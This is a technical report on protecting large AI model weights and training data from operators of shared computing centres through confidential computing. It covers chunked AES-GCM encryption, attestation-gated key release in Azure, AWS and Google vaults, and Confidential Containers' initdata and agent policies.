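# Protecting model weights and training data in shared AI computing centres

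## Who can read a model in a shared computing centre

Confidential computing lets a user run a program on someone else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the program's data. The processor isolates and encrypts the work. It can also sign a statement of what software it is running, which a remote user can check before sending secret data. Companies that build AI models care about this because they often run them on rented machines. Most of what a company paid for is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has more or less copied the model.

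A model provider, the party that owns the weights, might rent GPUs for a 400 GB model in a computing centre whose operator also serves the provider's competitors. That size is ordinary for a large model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran one with 397 billion parameters in an eight-bit format, which takes just under 400 GB at one byte per parameter.

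It is also ordinary for an operator to rent machines to rival labs while training models of its own. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while SpaceX's own AI lab, xAI, kept working in a separate one. Later that month, Willison (2026) quoted a SpaceX filing that said Anthropic was renting capacity in both centres for $1.25 billion a month. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million.

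### Where the weights and the data lie

On disk, a model is a set of large files. One common format is safetensors, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a simple header followed by raw numbers. According to the documentation on Docs.rs, the first eight bytes hold the length of the header, which lists every block of weights by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. A few lines of Python can load the file. The format doesn't hide its contents, and the names and shapes in the header reveal much of the model's design. Training data is even plainer. It consists of text, images or records, often already converted into the integers that a model takes as input.

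At start-up, the serving software reads the weights from disk into the main memory of the server, called the host, and copies them over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, into the GPU's memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights stay there for as long as the service runs, and that the GPU reads them again on every pass through the model. A B200, the GPU that Asad and Grunseid tested, has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 400 GB model needs at least three. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. If a model is spread over several servers, traffic also crosses the centre's network.

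Asad and Grunseid write that, without special protection, the host's operating system, the software that divides the server among customers, another tenant, or a person with physical access could read all of this, given enough privilege. Common serving software places weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, so Jain and colleagues argue that a thief could recover the layers, their shapes and their values from the raw bytes alone.

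Weights are somewhat less exposed during training than afterwards. Jain and colleagues note that weights in training change constantly and tend to sit in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a finished model stays the same for long periods on many rented machines. The training data benefits less, because it does not change during the run. It stays in storage throughout and passes through host memory in batches, so it is as steady a target as a finished model.

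### The parties and what each fears

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture (a design for others to build from) for delivering encrypted models to machines the model provider does not control. Its *Trust & Threat Model* chapter divides the work among seven parties. The table below summarizes the division.

| Party | Controls | The others rely on it for | Must not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving software, conditions for releasing the key | Defining which software may run | The data owner's stores, the platform's logs, administration of the machines |
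| Data owner | Rules on inputs, users and retention | Deciding what may enter and what logs may hold | Readable weights, model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, GPU settings, network, storage, scheduling | Keeping the service up, and logs free of sensitive content | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The software that isolates the work and proves what is running | Correct code and prompt patches | Readable weights, the data owner's inputs |
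| Key-release authority | The list of approved software, the key vault's settings | Enforcing the release conditions and keeping an audit trail | Administration of the servers |
| Application developer | The application and its handling of prompts | Authorisation and logging under the data owner's rules | Readable weights, model keys |
| End user | Prompts and files | Sending permitted inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

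NVIDIA assumes that a company runs the model inside its own environment, so the data owner and platform operator are close allies. In the shared centre they are separate firms, and the operator has other customers who would profit from a leak. The key-release authority therefore needs the closest scrutiny. By default, NVIDIA does not let this authority administer the servers. In the shared centre, the operator's staff must also not administer the authority. If they could edit its list of approved software, they could approve a program that copies the weights.

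The data owner has reason to fear the model provider as well as the operator. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that large customers were limiting their use of advanced models because they worried about their intellectual property, and that some insisted on zero data retention or on servers cut off from outside networks. The usual arrangements each favour one side. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture, keeping a model behind the provider's online interface protects the provider, running open weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data, and confidential computing is supposed to protect both. The operator has an interest too, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists as a requirement that the operator be able to assure both other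 parties that it cannot see the model or the data.

In an exchange on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's security commitments, Habryka thought it unlikely but not absurd that a large computing company would steal a customer's model. He estimated about a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft has an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. An Anthropic employee replied that he doubted such teams exist or that executives would approve, and that Anthropic's policy did not cover this threat. Another critic thought the harm to the company from being caught would far exceed any gain. These are guesses about motive, and neither side had much evidence. A technical scheme is attractive partly because customers would rely less on such guesses, at least for attacks that the scheme can block.

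### Why encrypted disks and connections are not enough

A hypervisor is the program that divides a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. It allocates their memory, so in an ordinary system it can also read that memory. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs, and it normally shares an operating system with other containers. Kubernetes is software that starts, moves and restarts containers across many machines. It groups containers into pods and runs the pods on nodes, which are usually virtual machines. A few services, known as the control plane, manage this work.

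The control plane can run code of its choosing on other machines, which the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, calls "remote code execution". Ordinary Kubernetes is designed to work this way. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that the infrastructure provider is usually treated as a trusted party, whereas confidential computing treats the provider and all its software as possible attackers.

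A model provider would normally encrypt the 400 GB before upload (encryption at rest) and send everything over encrypted connections (encryption in transit). Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable then gets nothing useful. But the GPU has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that an inference computation needs full access to weights, inputs and outputs, and that homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on data while it stays encrypted, is not yet mature enough for models of this size. So both the key and the decrypted weights have to be present somewhere in the centre.

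None of the obvious places to put the key protects it from an administrator. If it is in Kubernetes' own store of secrets, the cluster's administrator can fetch it. If the provider sends it directly to a virtual machine, the hypervisor's administrator can copy that machine's memory, which now holds both the key and the weights. The *Security Model* for an encrypted service from the AI company Cohere says that, without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory." The administrator could also start a tampered copy of the serving software, which would request the key in the usual way. A contract can forbid all this, and access rules can limit who is able to do it, but the operator enforces those rules on its own staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans,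 says that attackers or insiders can get round some traditional controls, and gives this as its reason for turning to encryption in use.

### Isolation, proof and the key

Encryption in use protects data from the machine's operator while the machine is processing it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the hardware feature that provides this protection, by isolating and encrypting part of the processor's work. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP apply the idea to a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, and encrypt its memory under keys that the hypervisor never holds. NVIDIA's GPUs have had a matching confidential-computing mode since the Hopper generation. It blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM.

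Sources disagree on whether the weights are also encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are. Jain and colleagues describe them as unencrypted there but protected by access controls, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. The difference hardly matters for an administrator at a keyboard, but it does for anyone who can probe the hardware or get past its firmware.

A confidential container is a container, or a pod of them, that runs inside its own small confidential VM. The open-source project Confidential Containers builds on an older one, Kata Containers, which already ran pods in lightweight virtual machines (Arm, *Confidential Containers*). Adding memory encryption to Kata was not enough, because ordinary Kata downloads a container's files on the host, where the host can read them, before passing them into the VM. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen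 and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) notes that the newer project instead downloads and unpacks the files inside the protected VM. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that the control plane may still be able to run code inside an otherwise isolated VM. Confidential Containers addresses this with a policy, enforced inside the VM, that can refuse the host's requests.

A remote model provider needs attestation to check that it is dealing with a TEE running the right software, because isolation alone does not show this. At launch, the hardware takes measurements of the software and configuration. These are cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even a single bit changes. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer, and the machine presents the signed report, called evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements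 that somebody approved in advance.

The model's key is kept in a key vault, a service that stores keys and controls their use. Here the vault is backed by a hardware security module (HSM), a device built so that keys cannot be copied out of it. A key broker has the attestation evidence checked and passes the key to the container only if the policy is met. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the provider ships a signed container image and encrypted weights, the operator schedules the container on a suitable node, and the weights are decrypted only after attestation succeeds. Red Hat (2026) concludes that this removes the host, hypervisor and cluster operators from the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

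### What the scheme claims to stop, and what it leaves out

In its threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to withstand, NVIDIA claims protection against four: an administrator reading the confidential VM's memory, an attacker taking readable weights from a node's storage, an attacker stealing keys from the ordinary secret stores of Kubernetes or of virtual machines, and someone attaching standard debugging tools to the running container. Red Hat describes similar protection in a comparison of roles. Infrastructure administrators still control hosts, networks and storage, and cluster administrators still control scheduling, but neither group can reach a workload's secrets or its unencrypted memory.

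NVIDIA lists many threats that its protections do not cover, including malicious code supplied by the model provider. Attestation proves which program is running but not whether it is malicious, so a data owner who cannot inspect the code still has to trust whoever wrote it. NVIDIA also excludes faulty code inside the container. An attacker who takes over the serving software with a malformed request is already inside the boundary, and the hardware will protect the attacker's work as well as the provider's. An application that writes prompts into its logs is also excluded. A compromised administrator at the key-release authority can defeat all the protections by approving the wrong software. The other exclusions are side channels (leaks through timing, cache use and similar traces), physical attack, and denial of service, since the operator can always delete the pod or refuse to run it.

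In the running case, the exclusion of physical attack matters most because the party under suspicion owns the building. Cohere's exclusion is narrower, listing as a remaining risk attacks that need "deep physical access", such as invasive probing of a chip. Researchers have also read protected memory using an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, which is a physical attack but less invasive than probing a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets a stricter standard for the most valuable models. For weights that leading state-backed groups might try to steal, it strongly recommends confidential computing and requires the TEE to include protection against physical attacks. By NVIDIA's own list, its architecture does not meet that standard without guards, locks and cameras that the model provider also controls or can at least check.

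Sharing a centre adds an exposure that is not on NVIDIA's list. According to Cohere, outsiders can see the timing and size of traffic, and which model is in use, even when the contents are safe. Cohere runs each customer's service on dedicated machines, which removes the risk from neighbouring tenants but also much of the cost savings of a shared centre.

These documents mostly do not cover training. NVIDIA's *Scope* limits the design to inference (running a finished model) and excludes training and fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues think a TEE could in principle cover a model's whole life, but they expect training to need larger infrastructure changes and to become harder to debug. A data owner who wants to protect a training set can use the same components, but has less published design work to follow.

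### The kinds of evidence

Design documents such as NVIDIA's set out what each part is supposed to do, and a careful reader can check them for gaps and contradictions but not for truth. Reverse engineering, taking a finished product apart to see how it works, can show whether the GPU behaves as its maker describes. Much is left to examine, since *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that several of the GPU's security engines appear in diagrams while their exact functions remain largely undocumented. Formal proofs can show whether an attacker on the network could subvert the messages that the machines exchange, assuming all the hardware works perfectly. Laboratory attacks test that assumption and give some idea of the money and access an attacker would need. Reports of vulnerabilities show what kinds of mistakes programmers have made in the container and key-broker software, though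 a short list may only mean that few people have looked. Performance measurements show how much the protection slows the system but not how strong it is, and Asad and Grunseid expressly take the security guarantee as given. Deployments can show whether anyone runs the whole scheme on real models, and outside tests can show what independent examiners found when they tried to break it.

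## Encrypting weights and data before upload and storing the keys

Working on its own machines, the model provider encrypts the weights with a data-encryption key, then encrypts that key with a key-encryption key, which it keeps in the vault. It also signs the container image that will run the model. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider also writes the conditions for releasing the key before the operator prepares the cluster. The centre receives only ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key.

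### Encrypting a 400 GB model in pieces

The usual method is AES-GCM, which the US standards agency NIST published in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007). It is authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals any change to it. AES uses a secret key to turn one 16-byte block into another. GCM applies AES to a series of counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bytes. It then combines the stream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. The recipient generates the same stream and flips the same bits back.

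CryptoSys' *AES-GCM authenticated encryption* lists four inputs: the key, a nonce (a number used only once with that key), the data, and optional additional data that is sent unencrypted. Encryption produces a ciphertext of the same length as the data, and a tag, which is a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If someone alters the ciphertext or the additional data, the tag no longer matches and the recipient rejects the message.

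GCM's block counter has only 32 bits, so the standard limits one encryption to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is just under 64 GiB (about 68.7 GB). A GitLab patch, *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM*, adds this limit to an open-source project. A 400 GB model is almost six times the limit for one encryption.

Six pieces would satisfy the rule. But a careful recipient uses no part of a piece until it has checked the tag, so it would have to hold tens of gigabytes before knowing whether the first byte was genuine. Smaller chunks avoid this, and several processor cores can decrypt them at once. With chunks of 64 MiB, or 67,108,864 bytes, the sum is

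400,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 5,960.5

so the provider ends up with 5,961 chunks, the last one about half full. Each needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. Together these take 5,961 × 28 = 166,908 bytes, or about 167 KB, which is negligible. Very small chunks would cost more. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, used frames of at most 1 KB, each with 32 bytes of nonce and tag, because their chip could read no more than that at once over PCIe. At that size the same model would carry almost 13 GB of nonces and tags.

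Every chunk encrypted under the same key needs a different nonce. Gueron (2026) warns in *DNDK-GCM* that reusing one can severely damage both secrecy and the detection of changes. Two chunks with the same key and nonce get the same stream, so anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the stream and gets the XOR of the original data. Suppose a provider encrypts its model with nonces 0 to 5,960, fine-tunes it, and encrypts the new version under the same key, starting again from 0. An operator that kept both files can see exactly which bits the fine-tuning changed, and if it obtains one version it can calculate the other. Using a new data-encryption key for every version prevents this. Gueron notes that many systems choose nonces at random instead, because keeping track of a counter can be burdensome or error-prone. Random 12-byte nonces are safe enough for 5,961 chunks, because the chance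 that any two coincide is about 2 in 10^22.

The tags do not protect the order of the chunks, because each tag covers only its own chunk. Every tag still matches if the operator swaps chunk 12 with chunk 4,000, along with their nonces and tags, repeats a chunk, or deletes the last thousand. The operator learns nothing about the weights this way, but it can make the provider serve a damaged model. The recipient can catch a swap by working out which nonce belongs at each position and rejecting any other. Vaswani and colleagues did this by having hardware check the tag and software compare the nonce. Another way is to put the chunk's number, the model's version and the total number of chunks into the additional data, which the tag also covers. The total is needed because chunk numbers alone would not show that the end of the file was missing.

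NIST is revising the standard. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces an end to tags shorter than 96 bits, which does not affect the 128-bit tags in this example. It also proposes a wider variant with a 64-bit block counter, which could encrypt a 400 GB file in one operation. As of June 2026, NIST had not yet written a draft.

### Two levels of keys

The data-encryption key is 32 bytes long in the strongest version of AES, and anyone who has it can read all 400 GB. The provider therefore wraps the key, or encrypts it with the key-encryption key, and can then store the wrapped key next to the ciphertext. NIST has had a separate standard for wrapping keys since 2012, and its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision of that standard too.

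With two levels of keys, changing the vault key takes little work. Someone with the right permissions unwraps the 32-byte key with the old vault key and wraps it with the new one, while the 400 GB stay where they are. With a single level, the provider would have to re-encrypt and re-upload all 5,961 chunks.

Changing the vault key works only while the data-encryption key is still secret. If a thief has taken the data-encryption key from a compromised container, they no longer need the vault. The provider then has to re-encrypt the whole model under a new data-encryption key, but the thief can still read any copy of the old ciphertext they kept. The provider also has to disable the old vault key after changing it, because it can still decrypt old wrapped copies of the data-encryption key.

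### Files, disk volumes and container layers

The container image holds the program that will receive the key. In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, it contains the inference server, start-up logic, code that loads the model, certificate handling and health checks. It leaves out unnecessary packages and any way for an administrator to log in. The provider signs the image, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* uses a tool called cosign for this. A valid signature shows who published the image and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't hide the contents. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* tells customers to assume that anyone can view an image and to keep secrets out of it, so the key cannot be stored there.

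The main choice is what to encrypt. NVIDIA allows model weights to be supplied in three ways: as encrypted files inside the container image, on encrypted storage that the container mounts, or as a download after the container has started.

Encrypting the model's files, as in the example above, gives the provider the most control. The provider chooses the chunk size and how to check the chunks' order, and it can put the encrypted files in any kind of storage. But the serving software expects ordinary safetensors files, so the provider must add code to decrypt them, and it is responsible for any mistakes with nonces. The operator can still see the files' names and sizes.

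An encrypted volume is a complete disk that the guest operating system decrypts block by block as it reads, so the serving software can use ordinary files and needs no changes. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the provider sends such a volume to the customer's storage and gives the key and policy to a key broker. The broker does not release the key to a container that has the volume but runs a different image, or runs the right image with different start-up arguments.

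Disk encryption does not stop an operator who controls the storage from replacing current data with an older copy. Google Cloud encrypts and integrity-protects its writable partition with dm-crypt, a Linux component, but acknowledges that an attacker could put back old ciphertext together with its old, valid tags. It considers such a rollback highly complex in its own setting. Weights are simple to protect against rollback because they do not change after upload. Google protects its read-only system partition with dm-verity, which checks each block against a tree of hashes with a single root hash. A provider could do the same for a volume of weights and fix the root hash in advance, so that any old block would fail the check.

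With encrypted container layers, the weights become part of the container image. An image is a stack of layers, each an archive of files, and NVIDIA's template uses a tool called ocicrypt to encrypt the layers that hold the model. The protected VM downloads these layers, so the host never unpacks them. The provider can then distribute code and weights together through an ordinary image registry. But because the image ties the two together, every new version of the weights requires a new image and a new hash for the release policy. For a 400 GB model that is updated on a different schedule from its serving software, separate files or a volume seem easier to manage.

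### How three cloud vaults attach conditions to a key

An ordinary key vault checks the identity of whoever sends a request. The key vaults of the three largest cloud companies can also check what software sent it, but they differ in what they return.

Microsoft's Azure releases the vault key itself. Azure does not normally export keys, and Microsoft describes a key with a release policy as the only exception. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes the steps. The customer creates an HSM-backed key, marks it exportable, and attaches a policy listing the required claims. An attestation service examines the machine and issues a signed token with claims about it, and the vault checks these claims against the policy. If they match, Azure encrypts the key under a public key that belongs to the protected environment, according to Microsoft's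 *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*. On an AMD confidential VM, the matching private key, which Microsoft calls an ephemeral key, belongs to the VM's virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most computers.

Microsoft's sample policy requires only that the machine be an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM and that it comply with Azure's own baseline. Neither requirement identifies a program, so any compliant VM with permission to use the key would pass, including one that runs software written to copy the weights. A model provider would have to add claims that identify its own approved software.

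In Amazon's cloud, AWS, the vault key stays in the vault. AWS's Nitro Enclaves are isolated environments inside a rented machine, and its NitroTPM feature extends similar attestation to whole machines. A program in an enclave sends the vault the wrapped data-encryption key and a signed attestation document. AWS checks the document against the conditions on the vault key, unwraps the data-encryption key, and encrypts it with a public key from the document so that only the enclave can read it. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes one such condition, a 384-bit hash of the enclave's image. A sample policy from AWS lets one role decrypt only if that hash matches, so it identifies the program, unlike Microsoft's sample.

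In Google's Confidential Space, the vault relies on a separate identity system. A container runs on a stripped-down operating system in a confidential VM. Google's attestation service checks the measurements and issues a token, which the customer's identity pool exchanges for one that Google's permission system accepts. The permissions on the vault key specify which attributes the token must have. Google Cloud says that a workload can also present the attestation tokens to AWS to reach data or keys stored there, because the tokens follow a common standard.

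An attacker who breaks into the container on AWS finds the data-encryption key of one model, but on Azure the attacker may find the key-encryption key, which decrypts every data-encryption key wrapped under it. A provider on Azure should therefore use a separate vault key for each model.

### Who can override the vault

An HSM prevents anyone from copying a key out of it, but whoever is allowed to change the release conditions controls what it releases. The table shows who can change those conditions.

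| Vault | What it hands over | Who could get round the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | The vault key, encrypted to the confidential VM | Anyone allowed to edit the policy, unless the customer has made it permanent |
| AWS | The data-encryption key, encrypted to the enclave | The key's administrators, and often the account's permission administrators |
| Google | The data-encryption key, for the approved workload | The data owner's own vault and identity-pool administrators |

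If a customer writes no policy for a new AWS key, AWS creates one that gives the account full access and lets IAM, the account's general permission system, grant access too. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns that any IAM administrator can then write a rule that bypasses the attestation condition. The security scanner Prowler rates this kind of gap as high severity. Its check *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* looks for the condition on every rule that permits decryption, since one rule without it is enough to let an ordinary program use the key.

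Azure lets the customer remove the power to change a release policy by marking the policy as immutable. Microsoft says nobody can then change it under any circumstances. This stops a corrupt administrator from altering the policy, but it also stops the provider from approving a repaired version of its software or refusing a flawed one. Because there are two levels of keys, the provider can work around this by creating a new vault key with a new policy, wrapping the same 32-byte data-encryption key under it, and deleting the old vault key.

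The cloud company is a possible attacker too. Microsoft writes that it designs and runs its vaults so that Microsoft and its agents cannot extract keys. Its more expensive Managed HSM gives the customer a security domain, which is a set of encrypted credentials. Microsoft cannot recover the vault without it, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. The customer splits control of the domain among several people who keep their keys offline. A thief who has the security domain and the key backups can build a second vault and decrypt everything, as Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a proof that the HSM itself generated a given key. Entrust's *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* (2026) describes a newer option in which the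 customer's own HSMs hold the controlling keys outside Azure.

The key vault is not independent of the cloud company if that company also decides whether the machine has passed attestation. Google runs the hypervisor, the virtual TPM, the VM's firmware and the attestation service, and its threat model excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself. Customers can divide these roles between companies. The security firm NCC Group (2025) tested Confidential Space with Intel's attestation service and with the protected data stored on AWS, and found no major vulnerabilities. On Azure, Microsoft's overview says that only its own attestation service works with key release, but its policy grammar says that others may work if their tokens have the right form. A provider who wants an outside verifier on Azure would have to test whether it works.

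The operator's staff must not be able to approve software, so the obvious arrangement, in which the operator runs the servers, the vault and the checking service, is the worst one for a shared centre. NVIDIA's division of labour partly resembles it, because the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values and control the key broker's configuration. In a shared centre, the model provider should set the reference values itself and keep the right to change them.

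The provider could keep its keys in a vault on its own premises or at an independent company. NVIDIA leaves the choice open. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that the open-source stack of May 2026 excludes the vault because it needs hardware-backed products, and the configuration template treats an external vault as the operator's choice, outside the release. In a version for plain confidential VMs, NVIDIA has the provider load its keys and policy into a vault at the customer's site. Containers can then restart without relying on an outside connection, but the hardware security module (HSM) is in the operator's building, so the provider would need to keep the administrators' credentials itself.

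Even when a key vault is independent, another party can control which machines receive the key. *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes the design of the security company Fortanix. One service checks the processor and the GPU and issues a short-lived certificate, and the vault releases the key to anyone who presents a certificate from the right authority. In Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, the customer sends its authority's root certificate to the model owner, who loads it into the vault. The model owner keeps the key, but the vault will accept every certificate from the customer's authority, so whoever controls that authority can decide which machines receive the key.

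### Training data from several owners

A training set may combine records from several firms or hospitals that do not want to show them to each other. Each can encrypt its records with its own key and release the key only to a job it has approved. Vaswani and colleagues, at Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore, built an early version of this into Graphcore's AI chip.

In the paper's design, the model developer first compiles the training program into a fixed set of files, with a manifest that describes the job. Each data owner prepares and encrypts its records on its own machines, and the developer and data owners then upload their files. A security chip on the circuit board issues a signed report that covers the manifest and the identity of every participant. Each owner checks the report and, if satisfied, sends its key in a form that only the security chip can read. By sending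 the key, an owner agrees to one particular job with particular partners, and it can then go offline. If the owners do not trust the developer, the paper suggests that all of them review the program, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same manifest.

The design numbers the encrypted frames by data stream and position, regardless of how the training program groups its examples, so an owner can encrypt a data set once and use it for several models. The chip has 1,472 cores, and each core can use only one key at a time, so separate groups of cores decrypt each owner's data and then exchange it inside the chip. The prototype used one chip, put all the data under a single key region, and trained small image-recognition models on 50,000 pictures.

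Cloud services now offer the same arrangement with ordinary confidential VMs. In Google's tutorial *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, two imaginary banks each set conditions on the use of their own customer data, and a job gets both sets only if it meets both banks' conditions. In Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, each participant administers its own vault and identity pool. One of the two also operates the machine, but neither can open the other's vault. NVIDIA's reference architecture excludes training, but the company's FLARE software for multi-party training has a design for confidential VMs. According to the NVFlare documentation, a confidential VM alone does not protect a model, so the design adds a special system image, measured start-up, and tighter controls on network and storage.

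Separate keys do not protect the owners from bad data or from what the job's results reveal. Google Cloud warns that a participant could submit malformed records to exploit a bug in the program, or skewed ones to learn about the other participants' data. It expects the program to guard against this, partly through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the output.

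### Checkpoints and the trained model

A training run saves checkpoints, copies of the model in its current state, so that it can resume after a failure. These usually go to the operator's storage, where an unencrypted checkpoint would expose the weights. Vaswani and colleagues encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the chip. The encryption nonces encode the run, the checkpoint's number, the chip and the position of the frame, so the operator cannot pass off part of one checkpoint as part of another.

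The checkpoint key comes from random numbers that all the participants contribute. The key is new for each run if even one participant sends a fresh number, and the chip can recreate an old run's key only if all participants agree to resume that run. One hospital can therefore block the reuse of a model trained on its records, at least from an encrypted checkpoint. The prototype did not yet include secure resumption.

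The design cannot guarantee that a checkpoint is the latest. The operator can supply an older one that is complete and has valid tags, much like the disk rollback that Google describes. This is a bigger problem for training than for finished weights, because checkpoints change during training and nobody can specify their hashes in advance. Vaswani and colleagues say a full solution needs trusted storage that survives a restart. Their signed report does include the number of the checkpoint from which the job resumes, so an owner who keeps its own record of the last number could refuse to release its key for an earlier one.

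The job also encrypts the finished model, using a key that only the recipients named for the job can obtain. The data owners have to check the list of recipients before releasing their own keys, because afterwards they cannot control who receives the model. The job can request a new data-encryption key for the model from a current cloud vault. AWS applies the same attestation conditions to generating a key as to decrypting one, so an approved enclave can obtain the key, encrypt the new weights in chunks and write only ciphertext to the centre's disks.

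## How a container proves itself and receives the key

After the upload, the operator holds 400 GB that it cannot read. The model cannot run until a container in the operator's building has the 32-byte data-encryption key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. In one example close to the running case, a manufacturer puts an encrypted machine-learning model on a customer's device and releases the key only if the device passes attestation.

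In remote attestation, the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks it, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to hand over a key. Here the attester is the confidential VM with its GPUs. The Confidential Containers project supplies the other two roles in a package called Trustee. Its Key Broker Service is the relying party, its Attestation Service is the verifier, and a third service stores the reference values.

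The key broker forwards the evidence to the Attestation Service without interpreting it and waits for a verdict. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because it resembles an employer asking a candidate's former employers to confirm a CV. In their passport model, the attester gets the verdict from the verifier and shows it to relying parties itself, which is how Fortanix's short-lived certificates work.

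### Starting a measured VM

Kubernetes picks a node for the pod, and the Kata software on that node starts a confidential VM. According to Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast product builds on Kata, the processor then hashes the VM's initial memory, including the kernel (the core of the operating system), the initramfs (a small file system used during start-up) and the kernel command line (the kernel's start-up options). The processor's firmware later signs a report that contains this hash.

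According to Microsoft, a remote party must also trust the virtual machine's firmware and root file system. The file system is too large to load at launch, but NVIDIA's guest kernel supports dm-verity, which can check it block by block. If the dm-verity root hash is on the kernel command line, the launch measurement covers the whole file system.

A program that is already running could report a false measurement of itself. Birkholz and colleagues therefore have each layer measure the next one before starting it, and they require that no layer be able to change the record of its own measurement.

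| Item | When the check happens | Where it appears in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | When the processor signs a report | Version numbers in the CPU report |
| VM firmware, kernel, initramfs, kernel command line | At launch | Launch measurements in the CPU report |
| Guest file system | Whenever the kernel reads a block | Through the root hash, if the launch measurement covers it |
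| Start-up configuration, including limits on the host's requests | Before the container software starts | A separate field of the CPU report |
| Container image | When the VM downloads it | Only through the rules in the start-up configuration |
| GPU firmware, driver and protection mode | After the VM has started | GPU report, whose hash is in the CPU report |

### Why the VM's measurement does not identify the container

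Confidential VM images are generic and the policy is specific to each workload, according to slides for the 2025 open-source conference FOSDEM. The provider's VM and a VM that the operator starts for itself on the next server can therefore have the same launch measurement. If the key broker checked nothing else, the operator could start the approved VM, run a container in it that copies the weights to the operator's own storage, and receive the key, because all the hardware evidence would be genuine.

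Confidential Containers puts the missing information in a file called initdata, which the user attaches to the pod. In the *Initdata Specification*, the untrusted host delivers this file to the VM and puts its hash in a field of the processor's report. The field is 48 bytes long on Intel TDX, which fits a SHA-384 hash exactly, but only 32 bytes on AMD SEV-SNP, where the hash loses its last 16 bytes. According to Edgeless Systems, a small program in the VM compares the file with the field before it applies the policy. This comparison fails if the host changes only the file, and if the host changes the field as well, the report no longer matches the provider's reference value.

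Initdata must not contain secrets, because the host can read it. Its hash depends on the exact bytes of the file, so the same settings written in two formats, such as JSON and TOML, have different hashes. A provider that reformats the file will stop its own container from receiving the key.

kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an account by a company that has tested confidential containers with IBM Research, lists three things that initdata can carry: a policy for the Kata agent, a policy for container images, and Trustee's address and certificate. The Kata agent is the program inside the VM that starts and manages containers at the host's request. Kubernetes needs it to run the pod, but an unrestricted agent would also carry out an administrator's command to open a shell in the container and read the weights.

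The agent's policy therefore specifies which requests the agent may accept. The sample policy in *Initdata Specification* refuses requests to run a new command in the container, copy files in, or read its output. It still allows the host to stop a process or collect usage statistics, which an operator needs to do. kvant points out that the policy must also cover the request that replaces the policy, because a host could otherwise loosen the rules and then run its command. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns users not to keep the permissive default policy in production and says they should at least block new commands.

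The image policy determines which program may run. In kvant, the VM downloads the image, checks its signature against the keys that initdata allows, and refuses to start an unsigned image. Alternatively, the policy can name the hash of the one image that may run. Signatures are more convenient because the provider can publish a new release without changing initdata. But they also allow every older image signed with the same key, including any with known security holes, and the operator chooses which one to start. For a shared centre, an exact hash therefore seems better, even though each release then needs a new reference value.

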